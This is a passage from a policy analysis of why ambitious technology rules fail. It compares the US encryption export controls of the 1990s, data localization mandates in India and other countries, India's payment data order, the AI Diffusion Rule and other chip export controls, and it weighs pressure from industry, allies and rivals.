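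Several people challenged the controls in court on free speech grounds. Philip Karn, an engineer, had permission to export a printed book containing source code, the human-readable text of a program, but not a disk with the same code. A judge dismissed his case in March 1996. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish his own encryption program, won his case. Judge Marilyn Patel ruled in April 1996 that source code is speech, and later that both the old and the new export rules were unconstitutional because they required permission before publication. In July 1998 another judge rejected a similar challenge by Peter Junger, a law professor. An appeals court upheld Bernstein's victory in May 1999, and the government asked it to reconsider.

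### From key recovery to the January 2000 rule

The administration started to give way in 1998. That spring Commerce Secretary William Daley said the policy was right but its implementation had failed. In September the administration announced it would drop the key recovery condition for 56-bit products, and Commerce issued the rule in December, just as the two-year offer was ending. Key recovery still had advantages for stronger products, which companies could export to 46 countries if a third party had access to the keys or the unencrypted text.

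In September 1999 the administration announced that it would give up the rest. Commerce published the new rule on 14 January 2000.

| Period | 56-bit products without key recovery | Longer keys without key recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Before December 1996 | Generally no exports, except to banks and American-owned subsidiaries | The same |
| From December 1996 | Exports for two years if the company was developing key recovery | Generally no exports, with some waivers for banking and finance |
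| From December 1998 | Exports after a review, except to seven countries | Exports for certain industries, including finance, insurance, health care and online commerce |
| From January 2000 | Exports after a review, except to seven countries and to foreign governments | The same |

Some controls remained. The government still had to review products before export, and companies had to report where they sent them. Exports to foreign governments needed a licence, though in July 2000 the administration waived this requirement for the European Union and eight other countries. Exports to the seven countries that the United States listed as sponsors of terrorism remained banned. Source code published openly and free of royalties was exempt.

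### Which cause was decisive?

Jarvis and Martin argue that the decisive cause was industry's warning that escrow would shut American companies out of foreign markets. They asked 55 people for interviews and spoke to 11. One of them, Bruce McConnell, who co-chaired the administration's committee on encryption, called industry "the strongest voice and the biggest factor". William Reinsch, who ran export controls at Commerce, did not think there was a single cause but said that the policy could not work if companies refused to cooperate. Of the 11, only Richard George of the NSA dismissed industry's influence. He credited the court rulings and public anger over privacy.

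Eleven people's memories after more than twenty years are weak evidence, but a bigger problem is that Jarvis and Martin treat the policy as over by late 1997. Commerce kept the key recovery condition on 56-bit products until December 1998 and broad limits on stronger products until January 2000, so their account leaves out most of the government's retreat. McConnell's time on the committee also ended in 1997.

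Other writers put more weight on Blaze's discovery. Kehl and colleagues call it the "final death blow" for Clipper, and Foley (2019), in *Regulating Contested Reality*, describes it as the last nail in the coffin. The timing fits the chip's failure, since the administration turned to private key holders within about two months of the news, but not that of the wider policy, whose export conditions came more than two years later and did not depend on Clipper's checksum. The cryptographers' 1997 paper, by contrast, applied to key recovery in general and appeared about sixteen months before the September 1998 announcement. Jim Dempsey, a civil liberties lawyer whom Jarvis and Martin interviewed, thought the paper stopped officials from claiming to know what they were doing.

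Public concern about civil liberties was intense from the start, but the government adopted the Clipper standard despite almost unanimous opposition. The courts may have had more influence at the end. The appeals court ruled for Bernstein four months before the September 1999 announcement, and the January 2000 rule exempted openly published source code, the subject of his case. McConnell remembered no policy document that treated the lawsuits as important, but he had left the committee by then.

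Pressure from Congress is also a more plausible explanation in 1999 than in 1997. In 2003 Vandana Pednekar-Magal and Peter Shields argued that the White House retreated because Congress was about to force it to. Jarvis and Martin's interviewees gave this explanation little weight. By the summer of 1999, however, 258 members of the House of Representatives, a clear majority, were sponsoring a bill to relax the controls. The last committees finished with it on 23 July, less than two months before the administration's announcement. The bill might still have failed, because the committees had produced five conflicting versions, two of which would have strengthened the President's power over exports.

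Foreign supply alone cannot explain when the government relaxed export controls. Foreign products already outnumbered American ones in the 1993 survey, and the government kept the controls for years afterwards.

Allied governments' refusal fits the 1998 retreat better. The administration accepted that key recovery needed international agreement and asked the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, to endorse it. Kehl and colleagues read the OECD's 1997 guidelines as a rejection, although the Congressional Research Service points out that the guidelines were neutral, because under them countries "may" allow access to keys. In October 1997, the European Commission clearly rejected the American approach as a threat to privacy and online commerce. Less than a year later, Washington dropped the condition on 56-bit products.

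Industry's opposition also predated 1998. Foley writes that industry leaders supported Clipper, but in 1993 a trade association of 26 large computer companies, including AT&T, criticised the plan. By 1998 companies were better organised. In March, more than 100 companies and other groups formed a coalition to lobby against the controls. They also had a better argument. After the European Commission's decision, they could say that American products with key recovery would have to compete with foreign products that lacked it. Stewart Baker, formerly the NSA's top lawyer, told Jarvis and Martin that nobody examined this argument closely. He thought escrow might have sold abroad if each country had held its own keys.

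The best evidence of industry's influence is who benefited from each concession. In December 1998 the government allowed exports of strong encryption to banks, insurers and online sellers, while privacy groups complained that individuals would gain little. A government responding mainly to civil liberties concerns would probably have started with individuals. The January 2000 changes satisfied the computer industry, but privacy groups still wanted Congress to write them into law so that a later administration could not reverse them.

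Industry pressure therefore probably did the most to end key recovery, but it succeeded only after allied governments declined to build matching systems. Congress and the courts deserve more credit for the January 2000 rule than Jarvis and Martin give them.

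## Data localization mandates in India, Indonesia, Vietnam and Brazil

In the 2010s several large developing countries began ordering companies to keep data about citizens inside the country. Washington sided with American technology companies against these orders, unlike in the encryption dispute, when it had fought them. India, Indonesia, Vietnam and Brazil all dropped or narrowed their broadest requirements, but India's central bank imposed a strict one on payment companies and eventually enforced it.

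### Why governments want data kept at home

One motive for data localization is police access. If Indian police need messages that an American company stores in the United States, the request normally goes through a treaty under which governments collect evidence for each other. The Carnegie Endowment's *How Would Data Localization Benefit India?* (2021) puts the average wait at ten months. The Indian government also hoped that localization would create jobs, prevent foreign surveillance and make data protection law easier to enforce. In 2018, a committee led by B. N. Srikrishna, a retired Supreme Court judge, reported that local data could also help India build an AI industry, according to Tech Policy Press' *Data Localization*.

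Governments can choose among several duties of very different weight:

- Under a mirroring duty, a company keeps one copy of the data in the country and may store and process other copies anywhere.
- Under an exclusive storage duty, the only lasting copy stays in the country, though the company may be allowed to send data abroad briefly for processing.
- Under a transfer ban, the company must both store and process the data in the country, and the data may not leave.

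Mirroring mainly costs a company a second set of servers. A transfer ban can force it to rebuild its service for a single country.

The Carnegie study questions whether any of these duties would give the police the data they want. An American company with a server in Mumbai still has to obey American law, which may forbid it to hand over the data. The study also scored nine policy designs, giving speed of access half the weight for police purposes. Light restrictions combined with agreements between governments scored best for police purposes, and local storage with processing allowed anywhere scored best for economic growth. The weights are a matter of judgement, and the study treats its scores as indicative, but the conflict with American law doesn't depend on the scores.

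### India's general data law, 2018 to 2026

The Srikrishna committee delivered a draft bill in July 2018. It would have required every organisation to keep a "serving copy" of all personal data on a server in India, according to *The Personal Data Protection (Draft) Bill, 2018*, a PRS Legislative Research briefing for legislators. The government could exempt some categories of data and label others "critical", which organisations could then process only in India. The draft defined neither "serving copy" nor "critical". PRS pointed out that a serving copy could be a live duplicate or an occasional backup, which would differ greatly in cost.

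The bill the government introduced in December 2019 required much less. According to PRS Legislative Research's *The Personal Data Protection Bill, 2019*, companies had to keep a copy in India only of sensitive data, such as health, financial and biometric records. They could send that data abroad for processing if the person explicitly consented and the transfer met other conditions. They could send ordinary personal data abroad freely. The bill kept the strict rules of the 2018 draft only for critical data, which companies still had to process in India. *Cross-Border Data Transfers and Data Localization Mandate under the Data Protection Regime* (Malviya and Singh, 2025) is therefore only partly right that the 2019 bill kept those rules.

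American officials and companies pressed India hard between the two versions. The Diplomat's *The Retreat of the Data Localization Brigade*, which covers events up to January 2020, describes Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and Facebook's policy chief, Nick Clegg, travelling to New Delhi to argue against localization. Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross repeatedly raised the issue in trade talks. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo reportedly considered restricting skilled-worker visas for countries with localization rules, and President Trump publicly opposed such rules at the 2019 G20 summit in Osaka. A US government report on trade barriers, which Law.asia quotes, predicted that India's proposals would be "significant barriers to digital trade".

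Japan used the same summit to promote a declaration on the free flow of data, and more than 50 countries signed it. India refused because it wanted any such rules to come from the World Trade Organization.

Localization also had powerful Indian supporters. Mukesh Ambani, chairman of the conglomerate Reliance, presented it as a defence against "data colonization" by Western companies. Large Indian firms could afford local data centres, while small start-ups worried about the cost.

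A parliamentary committee spent two years on India's Personal Data Protection Bill and reported in December 2021. The government withdrew the bill on 3 August 2022. The information technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, explained that the committee had recommended 81 amendments to a bill of 99 sections, which he called "practically re-writing the entire Bill" (quoted in DNA's *81 amendments recommended by JPC in 99 sections of Data Protection Bill*). One critic wrote "Big Tech won. India lost" in a post quoted in Deccan Herald's *Centre withdraws Data Protection Bill from Lok Sabha*. Inside Trade's *India withdraws controversial Personal Data Protection Bill* (2022) notes that American business groups and the US Trade Representative had identified the bill as a potential trade barrier.

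The number of amendments explains why the government started again, but not why the next version had no local storage requirement. Business Standard's *Centre withdraws Personal Data Protection Bill, industry disappointed* (2022) reports that Vaishnaw also said the committee had raised many issues beyond the scope of a modern privacy law. That doesn't fully explain the change either, because localization was in the bill before the committee saw it. American pressure would explain it better, but so would new doubts among officials about whether local storage would help the police.

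The government's next draft, later in 2022, would have allowed transfers only to countries it had approved. The Digital Personal Data Protection Act of August 2023 reversed that by letting companies send personal data anywhere unless the government restricts transfers to a particular country. According to an analysis from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the Act requires no class of data to stay in India but leaves stricter rules for particular sectors in place.

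The implementing rules of November 2025 then gave the government a way to bring localization back. Rule 13 covers "significant data fiduciaries", companies that the government designates based on factors such as the amount or sensitivity of the data they handle. These companies must keep in India any personal data that the government specifies on a committee's advice, along with the traffic data about its movement. For that data, the rule is stricter than the mirroring proposed in the 2018 draft, because the data cannot leave India at all. Malviya and Singh, writing about an earlier draft of the rules, call the approach regressive because it would apply however safe the destination was.

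| Stage | Duty | Legal status |
|---|---|---|
| Draft bill, July 2018 | Keep a copy of all personal data in India; process critical data only in India | Never law |
| Bill, December 2019 | Keep a copy of sensitive data in India; process critical data only in India | Withdrawn August 2022 |
| Draft bill, 2022 | Send data only to approved countries | Never law |
| Act, August 2023 | Send no data to countries that the government restricts | Law, but this section has not started |
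| Rules, November 2025 | Designated companies keep government-specified data in India | Due to start May 2027 |

The transfer and localization rules do not take effect until 13 May 2027, according to Sharma in *The $1 trillion digital ambition hits its regulatory clock*. The government had published no list of restricted countries by September 2026, according to Dhumal in *The DPDP cross-border transfer rules aren't live yet*, although lawyers were already rewriting contracts as if the transfer rule applied. In August, the board that is supposed to enforce the Act had been established in law but did not exist in practice, according to Chaudhary (2026) in *India's Data Protection Board*.

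India has never had a general data localization requirement in force. It abandoned proposals for one and has since given itself the power to impose a narrower requirement.

### Indonesia, Vietnam and Brazil

Indonesia's Regulation 82 of 2012 made it binding on anyone running electronic systems for "public services" to put a data centre in the country. The term was vague enough to worry private companies, which had until October 2017 to comply. Regulation 71 replaced it in October 2019 and limited the duty to public bodies and organisations running systems on their behalf. It exempted public bodies in banking and finance, and it let the rest store data abroad if the government decided that the storage technology they needed was not available in Indonesia.

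Indonesia dropped its requirement that private companies store data in the country, but it secured the access it wanted by requiring them to open their data to Indonesian authorities for supervision and law enforcement.

The Diplomat reports that Visa and Mastercard worked with American trade officials to loosen Indonesia's rules for domestic payments. In November 2018, Indonesian cloud and internet trade associations publicly opposed a broader loosening of data localization rules, because the requirement to store data locally had brought business to local data centres. The government went ahead anyway. American pressure continued after 2019, and in July 2025, as part of a deal that lowered American tariffs, Indonesia promised to give companies certainty about moving personal data to the United States.

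Vietnam took longer to retreat because its localization requirement depended on an implementing decree. Article 26(3) of the 2018 Cybersecurity Law covered domestic and foreign companies that provided telecommunications, internet or related services and handled Vietnamese users' data. They had to store that data in Vietnam for a period the government would set, and foreign companies also had to open a branch or representative office there. The law took effect on 1 January 2019. An early draft of the decree applied the requirement to almost every kind of online business, including shops, games, payments, social media and email.

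In 2019 Vietnam's Ministry of Public Security drafted a much narrower version. A company would have to store data locally only if it provided an online service, handled Vietnamese users' data, and had failed to act or had resisted the authorities after they told it that people were using its service to break the law.

The final decree, issued in August 2022, kept this approach for foreign companies but limited it to ten kinds of service and gave companies twelve months to comply after an order from the minister. Companies incorporated in Vietnam, including subsidiaries of foreign companies, had to store the data without an order. For a company like Facebook, localization had become a penalty for refusing to cooperate with the police. That may have suited the ministry, since it could demand cooperation without forcing foreign services out of the country.

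Google and Facebook had lobbied through the Asia Internet Coalition, which warned that localization would reduce investment and growth. *The Cost of Data Localization Policies*, a study by ITIF, an American think tank that opposes localization, offers some support for the warning. Its model predicts higher import prices and less trade in five Asian economies, including Indonesia and Vietnam, and ranks Vietnam's measures as the most restrictive. But the model includes proposed measures as well as enacted ones, so it is weak evidence of what companies had to do.

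The Diplomat credits corporate lobbying with finally persuading India, Indonesia and Vietnam to relax their data storage requirements. Its evidence is that the governments narrowed the requirements after companies and American officials lobbied them, but it quotes no Indonesian or Vietnamese official giving lobbying as the reason. It also notes that all three governments kept the power to intervene when a foreign company refused them data. They may have relaxed the storage requirements partly because they could get access by other means.

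Vietnam has since moved to replace the 2018 law itself, with a new cybersecurity law that its National Assembly passed in December 2025.

Brazil's localization proposal never became law. After Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about American spying, including on President Dilma Rousseff, her government added a clause to a pending internet bill to let it order companies to store Brazilians' data in the country. Internet companies objected, and the government dropped the clause in March 2014 to get the rest of the bill through a divided lower house. The law instead applied Brazilian privacy rules to companies that collected data in Brazil, wherever they stored it. The Carnegie study later recommended a similar approach for India, with the government claiming legal authority over companies directly instead of relying on the location of their servers. Brazil's general data protection law of 2018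 also set conditions for transferring data abroad without requiring local storage.

### The payment rule that India enforced

In April 2018, three months before the Srikrishna committee delivered its draft, India's central bank sent banks and payment companies a short letter, *Storage of Payment System Data* (Reserve Bank of India, 2018). It required payment system providers to store all their payment data "in a system only in India", although they could also keep data on the foreign part of an international transaction abroad. Providers had six months to comply. They had to report their compliance by 15 October and submit a board-approved auditor's report by the end of the year.

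The Reserve Bank of India gave one reason for its localization order, that it needed "unfettered supervisory access" to the data. It issued the order under a 2007 law on payment systems and did not need a vote in parliament.

Foreign card companies fought the order much as technology companies fought the general bill. PaymentsJournal's *Mastercard Calls Out Indian Prime Minister on Nationalism for Payment Cards* reports that Mastercard complained to the US Trade Representative in June 2018 about "a series of protectionist measures" in India. In October, just before the deadline, US senators wrote to Prime Minister Narendra Modi. By then the Reserve Bank had told the companies that it would neither extend the deadline nor accept mirroring, according to The Daily Star's *US senators urge India to soften data localisation stance*.

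In *India's Ban on 'System Providers'*, Bhatia (2021) describes compliance after the October 2018 deadline as sporadic and thinks the Reserve Bank held off enforcement while it negotiated. Some banks argued that the order did not apply to them because they held their licences under a different law. In June 2019 the Reserve Bank clarified in *Storage of Payment System Data* (2019) that the order did cover banks. Companies could process payments abroad, but they had to delete the data there and bring it back to India within one business day or 24 hours, whichever came first.

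This made compliance easier for companies with processing centres abroad, but they still could not keep a foreign copy of domestic payment data, so the order remained stricter than a mirroring requirement.

The first penalties came in 2021, two and a half years after the deadline. In April the Reserve Bank barred American Express and Diners Club from taking new domestic customers starting 1 May (Reserve Bank of India, *RBI takes supervisory action on Card Networks*, 2021). In July the Reserve Bank of India (2021) did the same to Mastercard, which had about a third of the Indian card network market. Existing cardholders could keep using their cards.

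American officials tried to help Mastercard. In US government emails reported by Reuters, a senior trade official privately called the measures "draconian" and described Mastercard's "full court press" in Washington (Kalra, 2021). The Reserve Bank kept the ban until June 2022, when it lifted it because Mastercard had shown "satisfactory compliance" (Reserve Bank of India, 2022). It lifted the other two bans for the same reason, including the one on American Express in August 2022, the same month the government withdrew the general data bill.

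### Why the payment order held

Neither American pressure nor support from local business can by itself explain the different outcomes. Washington opposed both the payment order and the general bill. American Banker's *India's payments data rules invite a White House response* reports that the Indian payment company Paytm lobbied for the payment order. But Reliance supported the general bill, and Indonesia's data centre industry failed to save Regulation 82.

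The Reserve Bank's licensing power probably mattered most. Payment companies need its authorisation to operate in India, so it could block a company's growth without going to court or cutting off existing cardholders. The penalty was also easier for India to bear because more than half of the country's debit and credit cards already used RuPay, the national card network. Banks that issued Mastercard cards still feared losing income. India's general bill, by contrast, relied on an authority that did not yet exist, and Vietnam's police ministry was dealing with companies that might have no office in the country.

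Limiting the order to one sector also helped. The Carnegie study's main objection to localization is that a local server gives a government no new legal claim to the data. The Reserve Bank already had legal authority over payment companies, so it needed access to the data, which local storage could provide. The order affected fewer companies than a general law would have. Companies from Facebook to small start-ups could object to storing every kind of personal data in India, but most had little reason to oppose a rule about card records.

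The order was short and imposed only one main duty, so lobbyists had few exceptions or definitions to bargain over. But it was vague enough for banks to dispute whether it covered them, and the Reserve Bank took more than a year to publish its answers.

Many companies missed the six-month deadline, which limited its effect. But the deadline made the duty binding while negotiations were still dragging on, so companies were arguing about how to comply with an existing rule. Opponents of the general bill, by contrast, had four years to stop it from becoming law.

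A single order that combined all these features cannot show how much each contributed, but the timing points to the licensing power. In 2020 the payment order looked like another failed localization rule, because its deadline had long passed and the Reserve Bank had not penalized the companies that ignored it. American Express, Diners Club and Mastercard satisfied the Reserve Bank only after it stopped them from signing up new customers. The order was still in force in September 2026, and it will override the more permissive transfer rules that start in 2027.

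## The view that foreign governments bring the rules down

The argument that foreign governments bring down ambitious technology rules has four steps:

1. A rule on a technology that crosses borders works only if other states help to enforce it, or at least tolerate it.
2. The rule costs those states something, such as money, access to the technology or standing among their neighbours.
3. They can respond by withholding help, buying from another supplier or retaliating.
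4. The government behind the rule decides that this response would hurt more than giving up the rule, and it retreats.

AI chips illustrate the first step. American officials can stop a shipment from leaving the United States, but once the chips are in a warehouse in Singapore, only Singapore's police can search the building. *Singapore presses US on new AI chip export rules* (Stan, 2026) reports that Singapore is still investigating Megaspeed, a local company that bought Nvidia chips. Malaysia is looking into alleged re-exports of chips, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions* (2026). American officials would have trouble replacing either inquiry with their own.

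The later steps of this argument are less well supported. Many countries that dislike a rule have little to withhold in response, and governments rarely publish their real reasons for backing down.

Foreign governments can apply pressure in several ways. Allies can decline to join a scheme that depends on them, as European governments did with key recovery in the 1990s. Trading partners can threaten a country's exports or investment, as the United States did to India over data localization. A rival can offer to lift one of its own restrictions in exchange for a rule's suspension, which is how the Affiliates Rule was suspended in 2025.

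### What the allies said about the AI Diffusion Rule

The Diffusion Rule gave eighteen allies and partners almost unrestricted access to advanced chips and restricted more than 120 other countries, by Eunews' count. The European Commission objected on the day Washington announced it. In the *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič*, the commissioners responsible for technology and trade said the EU should be able to buy American chips without limits and called the EU "an economic opportunity for the US, not a security risk". They had already complained to the Biden administration, and they said they looked forward to dealing with the next one, which would take office a week later.

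Seventeen of the EU's 27 members were in the restricted group, and DIGITIMES reports that they saw this as discrimination. The *Joint Statement of the Foreign Affairs Ministers of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania* warned of "artificial divisions in the EU Single Market" and of damage to the three countries' AI industries. The single market is supposed to let a company from one member state operate in another on equal terms. Under the Diffusion Rule, a German company could have filled a data centre in Germany with American chips but would have faced limits on what it could install in Estonia.

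DIGITALEUROPE (2025), which represents technology companies in Europe, made a similar complaint in its formal comment to BIS, adding that the rule treated NATO members unequally. The comment is dated 12 May, the day before Commerce announced that it would not enforce the rule, so it very probably came too late to influence the decision.

These protests were mainly about how countries were ranked. None of the three statements disputed that China should be kept from getting advanced chips or that large data centres needed protection. The Baltic ministers objected to being left off a list that included Finland and Sweden.

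It is less clear what the Europeans could have done if Washington had ignored them. *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security* (2026), a report from the Brussels think tank CERRE, points out that Europe has companies and research centres critical to AI, and that the EU and the United States worked closely on export controls after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. So Europe could withhold cooperation that matters to Washington. But CERRE also thinks disagreement among member states limits what the EU can do with these assets. The Diffusion Rule probably made that worse, because the ten members with free access had much less reason to fight the rule.

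### Governments that wanted their own terms

Switzerland, Israel, India and the Gulf states were also in the restricted group. Switzerland and Israel are close partners of the United States with strong technology industries, but they faced the same default cap as countries with far weaker ties to Washington. A government in this position could campaign against the whole rule or seek an arrangement for itself.

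The Gulf states gained the most from separate deals. On 13 May 2025, the day Commerce abandoned the rule, President Trump was in Riyadh and Nvidia announced a sale of 18,000 of its newest chips to Humain, a Saudi state-owned AI company. Two days later, in Abu Dhabi, the American and Emirati governments presented plans for a five-gigawatt AI campus. If an H100 uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment, five gigawatts would run roughly 3.5 million of them. The Diffusion Rule's default cap for the whole of the UAE was 50,000. Approved data centre operators could have added to that, but not nearly enough to fill the campus.

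India had also started negotiating before the United States dropped the rule. In February 2025, Trump and Prime Minister Modi agreed to draw up a plan for building large-scale American AI infrastructure in India.

In August 2025, as part of a wider trade agreement, the EU said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips and to adopt security requirements in line with those of the United States, to stop the technology from leaking to "destinations of concern". This was largely consistent with the Commission's position in January, when it had objected to unequal access but not to security conditions. It suggests that BIS might have obtained some of the safeguards it wanted from Europe without ranking EU member states.

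This bargaining fits the view that pressure from partners helped to end the Diffusion Rule. It also fits a less flattering explanation, that the new administration wanted to negotiate access country by country and the rule's published quotas were in the way. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, a law firm's analysis of the options for a replacement, suggested that new restrictions could give the United States leverage in trade talks. A licence that officials can grant or refuse gives them more leverage in a negotiation than a formula that applies to everyone. On this reading, Washington dropped the rule to strengthen its own bargaining position, not because foreign governments forced it to.

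### How the United States stopped a Chinese wireless standard

American officials have also used this kind of pressure against other governments' rules. In 2003 China published WAPI, its own security standard for Wi-Fi, and made it compulsory for wireless equipment sold in the country. Companies had until 1 June 2004 to comply.

WAPI relied on a secret cipher, as the Clipper chip had. The Chinese government gave the cipher only to a small group of Chinese companies, many of them potential competitors of the foreign manufacturers selling in China. To keep selling there, a foreign manufacturer had to work with one of these companies and probably show it technical details of its products.

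Intel said it would stop selling its Wi-Fi chips in China rather than comply. In March 2004 Secretary of State Colin Powell, Commerce Secretary Donald Evans and Trade Representative Robert Zoellick wrote jointly to the Chinese government, objecting to the standard as a barrier to trade. On 21 April, less than six weeks before the deadline, China agreed to postpone the requirement indefinitely at a meeting of the two countries' trade commission in Washington.

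The four-step argument fits WAPI well. China needed foreign companies to build the standard into their chips, the standard threatened their business, and their government had leverage over a country that had joined the World Trade Organization only in 2001. But Intel's threat may have mattered as much as the letter. Chinese laptop makers depended on American chips, so they had their own reasons to want the standard gone. WAPI also came back in a weaker form. From about 2009, Chinese regulators approved phones with Wi-Fi only if they also supported WAPI. Foreign companies accepted this because they could keep the international standard alongside it.

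### The Affiliates Rule and the bargain with China

The clearest case of a foreign government bringing down an American technology rule involves a rival of the United States. BIS keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations that generally cannot receive certain American goods without a licence. Before September 2025, a restriction on a listed company did not automatically cover its subsidiaries, so the company might keep buying through an unlisted subsidiary.

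The Affiliates Rule closed this gap. It extended the restrictions to any non-American company at least half owned, directly or indirectly, by listed organisations, according to *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year*, a note by Egan, Fisch and colleagues at the law firm Skadden. It also covered companies owned by organisations on a separate list of military buyers or under some Treasury sanctions. BIS added the stakes together, so a company with one listed owner holding 30% and another holding 25% was covered even though neither had control. An exporter that could not verify the percentages needed a licence, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Was It a Bird, Was It a Plane?* (2025).

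The rule took effect on 29 September 2025 and required immediate compliance. BIS tried to limit the effect on allies by issuing a temporary general licence, which allowed transactions with specified allied countries and with joint ventures led by American or allied companies in most other places. If allies' resistance were the main danger to rules like this, the licence should have helped to protect this one.

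On 9 October China announced sweeping controls on exports of rare earths, a group of metals that manufacturers need for powerful magnets in cars, electronics and weapons. China refines most of the world's supply. Trump and President Xi Jinping met in South Korea on 30 October, and the United States agreed to suspend the Affiliates Rule for a year while China suspended its new controls for the same period.

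ArentFox Schiff reports that the Treasury Secretary, rather than BIS, revealed the suspension in a television interview, and that the White House confirmed it in a fact sheet two days later. BIS published the formal suspension on 10 November.

Egan and colleagues attribute the suspension to a deal with China, but the suspension covered the whole rule, including affiliates of listed companies that had nothing to do with China. They also note that the rule had broad support in both American parties, so weak political support at home is a poor explanation for its suspension. Companies' dislike of having to trace their customers' owners doesn't explain why the two governments suspended their measures together and for the same length of time.

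The rule was due to return automatically on 10 November 2026, but the day before, BIS extended the suspension to 10 January 2027. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) gives no policy reason, but China's announcements on the same day suggest a likely one. According to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026), Beijing extended its suspension of export controls on sixteen American organisations by two months to carry out what the two sides had agreed in trade talks. AsiaOne's *China extends US trade truce by 2 months* (2026) describes China's measures as an extension of the whole truce.

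The first step of the argument doesn't apply to the Affiliates Rule, because Washington didn't need China's help to make American exporters check who owned their customers. But it did need China's rare earths, which had nothing to do with the rule's subject. A rule can therefore be enforceable, popular at home and acceptable to allies, and still collapse because a rival controls something the issuing government needs more than the rule.

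This kind of bargain has limits, though. China had secured the suspension of one rule, and Washington kept to that while it tightened another. The Straits Times' *US to curb China’s access to AI chips* (2026) reports that the administration issued its November 2026 rule on chips and remote access just as Trump was setting out for another meeting with Xi. China still had its rare earths, and the truce had two months left to run. The meeting was friendly, but *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that it left the disputes over AI chips and export controls open. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) count the new chip controls among the strains on the relationship.

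### Was diplomacy the real reason for dropping the Diffusion Rule?

The main evidence that allies helped bring down the Diffusion Rule is Commerce's complaint about "second-tier status", which is close to what the Europeans had been saying since January.

But an official who drops a rule for other reasons has reason to cite diplomacy, because respect for allies sounds better than giving in to a chip company. Kharon noted at the time that BIS's reasons matched the criticisms from industry, where Nvidia had been the most prominent opponent. BIS also put the harm to American innovation ahead of the harm to diplomacy.

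The administration's other actions also cast doubt on the diplomatic reason. On 2 April 2025, six weeks before Commerce's announcement, Trump imposed new tariffs on nearly every country in the world, including the allies that the Diffusion Rule favoured. He suspended many of them a week later, but a government worried about offending dozens of countries would not have imposed them in the first place. In June 2026 the administration went further than the Diffusion Rule in one respect. Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026) reports that it barred foreign nationals, including those from close allies, from using two of the most capable models from the American AI company Anthropic, which had to cut off all users outside the United States.

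The timing is another difficulty for this view. The Commission complained on 13 January 2025, and the Biden administration, which had heard the same concerns privately, still published the rule two days later. The Commission got what it wanted only after the administration changed. European pressure may have given the new administration a reason to act, or just a good argument for something it already wanted to do, and Commerce's statement is consistent with both.

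The protests may still have had some effect. Trump's tariffs brought in money and could be traded for concessions, while a cap on chip sales mostly reduced American exports. An administration that generally didn't care about its allies' feelings could still see no point in annoying them by refusing to sell them chips.

### New licence requirements for five friendly countries

In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended its licence requirements to four South-East Asian countries and Brazil. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) warns that countries that "tolerate evasion" could face import restrictions, further licence requirements or a lower status in the export control system. If resistance from friendly governments had taught Washington to avoid such rules, it should have hesitated to extend them, rather than threatening retaliation itself.

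The first responses were mild. Singapore said it did not condone companies using their links to the country to get round other countries' laws, and called itself a "trusted international business hub" (Ang, *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*, 2026). Its ministers opened talks with American officials. Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion in data centre investment since 2021, but its trade minister said operators should comply with the US AI chip rules (AsiaOne, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026). The government planned to notify all 117 approved data centre projects once Washington had formally explained the requirements.

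Defenders of the ally-friction view can reply that singling out five countries causes much less friction than ranking the whole world. The Diffusion Rule offended well over a hundred governments, including most of the EU, and gave them a shared complaint. The new requirements affect five countries, none of them in Europe, and BIS justified the requirements by citing the risk that buyers would divert chips to China. A government can reduce that risk, for example by prosecuting smugglers, whereas Estonia had no obvious way to earn a place among the eighteen. BIS also exempted American-owned companies, which protects much of the investment these countries care about.

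This reply is plausible, and the treatment of Europe supports it, since the Baltic states no longer need licences. But BIS may have chosen the five countries only because it thought chips were leaking through them. In that case the list would be the same even if nobody in Washington had considered the diplomatic consequences.

Malaysia's position has also hardened. By 1 December, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim accepted the rule for American companies but rejected limits on investors from elsewhere, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). By 6 December, he had told two ministers to meet chip makers and assess the effect on jobs. He thought tens of thousands of jobs could be at risk. The Straits Times' *Malaysian PM Anwar wants ministers to assess impact of US chip restrictions* (2026) adds that he and Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence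 Wong, discussed the matter when they met. If the two governments now press Washington together, a rule aimed at a few countries could face some of the joint opposition that the Diffusion Rule faced.

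## The view that the cost to industry brings the rules down

American companies opposed the Diffusion Rule alongside foreign governments, and the companies had easier access to the officials who could drop it. Many explanations of why technology rules collapse start with what compliance would have cost such companies.

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson explained why a small group with a lot at stake often beats a much larger group whose members each have little at stake. Suppose a rule would cost five companies $1 billion each and would be worth $20 to each of 300 million citizens. The benefits come to $6 billion and the costs to $5 billion, so the country as a whole gains. But if a $50 million campaign had more than a 5% chance of killing the rule, any one of the companies would profit from paying for the whole campaign, even if the other four contributed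 nothing. Few citizens would give up a day's work to defend $20, especially as they would get it anyway if other people did the defending. (The numbers are invented.)

The political scientist James Q. Wilson applied this reasoning to regulation. When a few companies bear the cost of a rule and the general public benefits, he argued, the rule usually passes only if a determined politician, official or campaigner takes up the cause. He called this entrepreneurial politics. Such a rule is therefore in danger if its champions leave before anyone has to obey it. The officials who wrote the Diffusion Rule left office five days after publishing it.

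Companies are in an especially strong position to argue against a rule in the months before its compliance date, when they can already list the contracts they expect to lose but the benefits have not started. The benefits of export controls are hard to see even later, because they consist of chips that nobody diverted and models that nobody stole. Some costs also arrive before the compliance date. Nvidia complained in January 2025 that the rule was already harming American interests, before anyone had to comply. According to Microsoft's *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep*, customers in capped countries had begun to worry that they would not be able to buy enough computing power.

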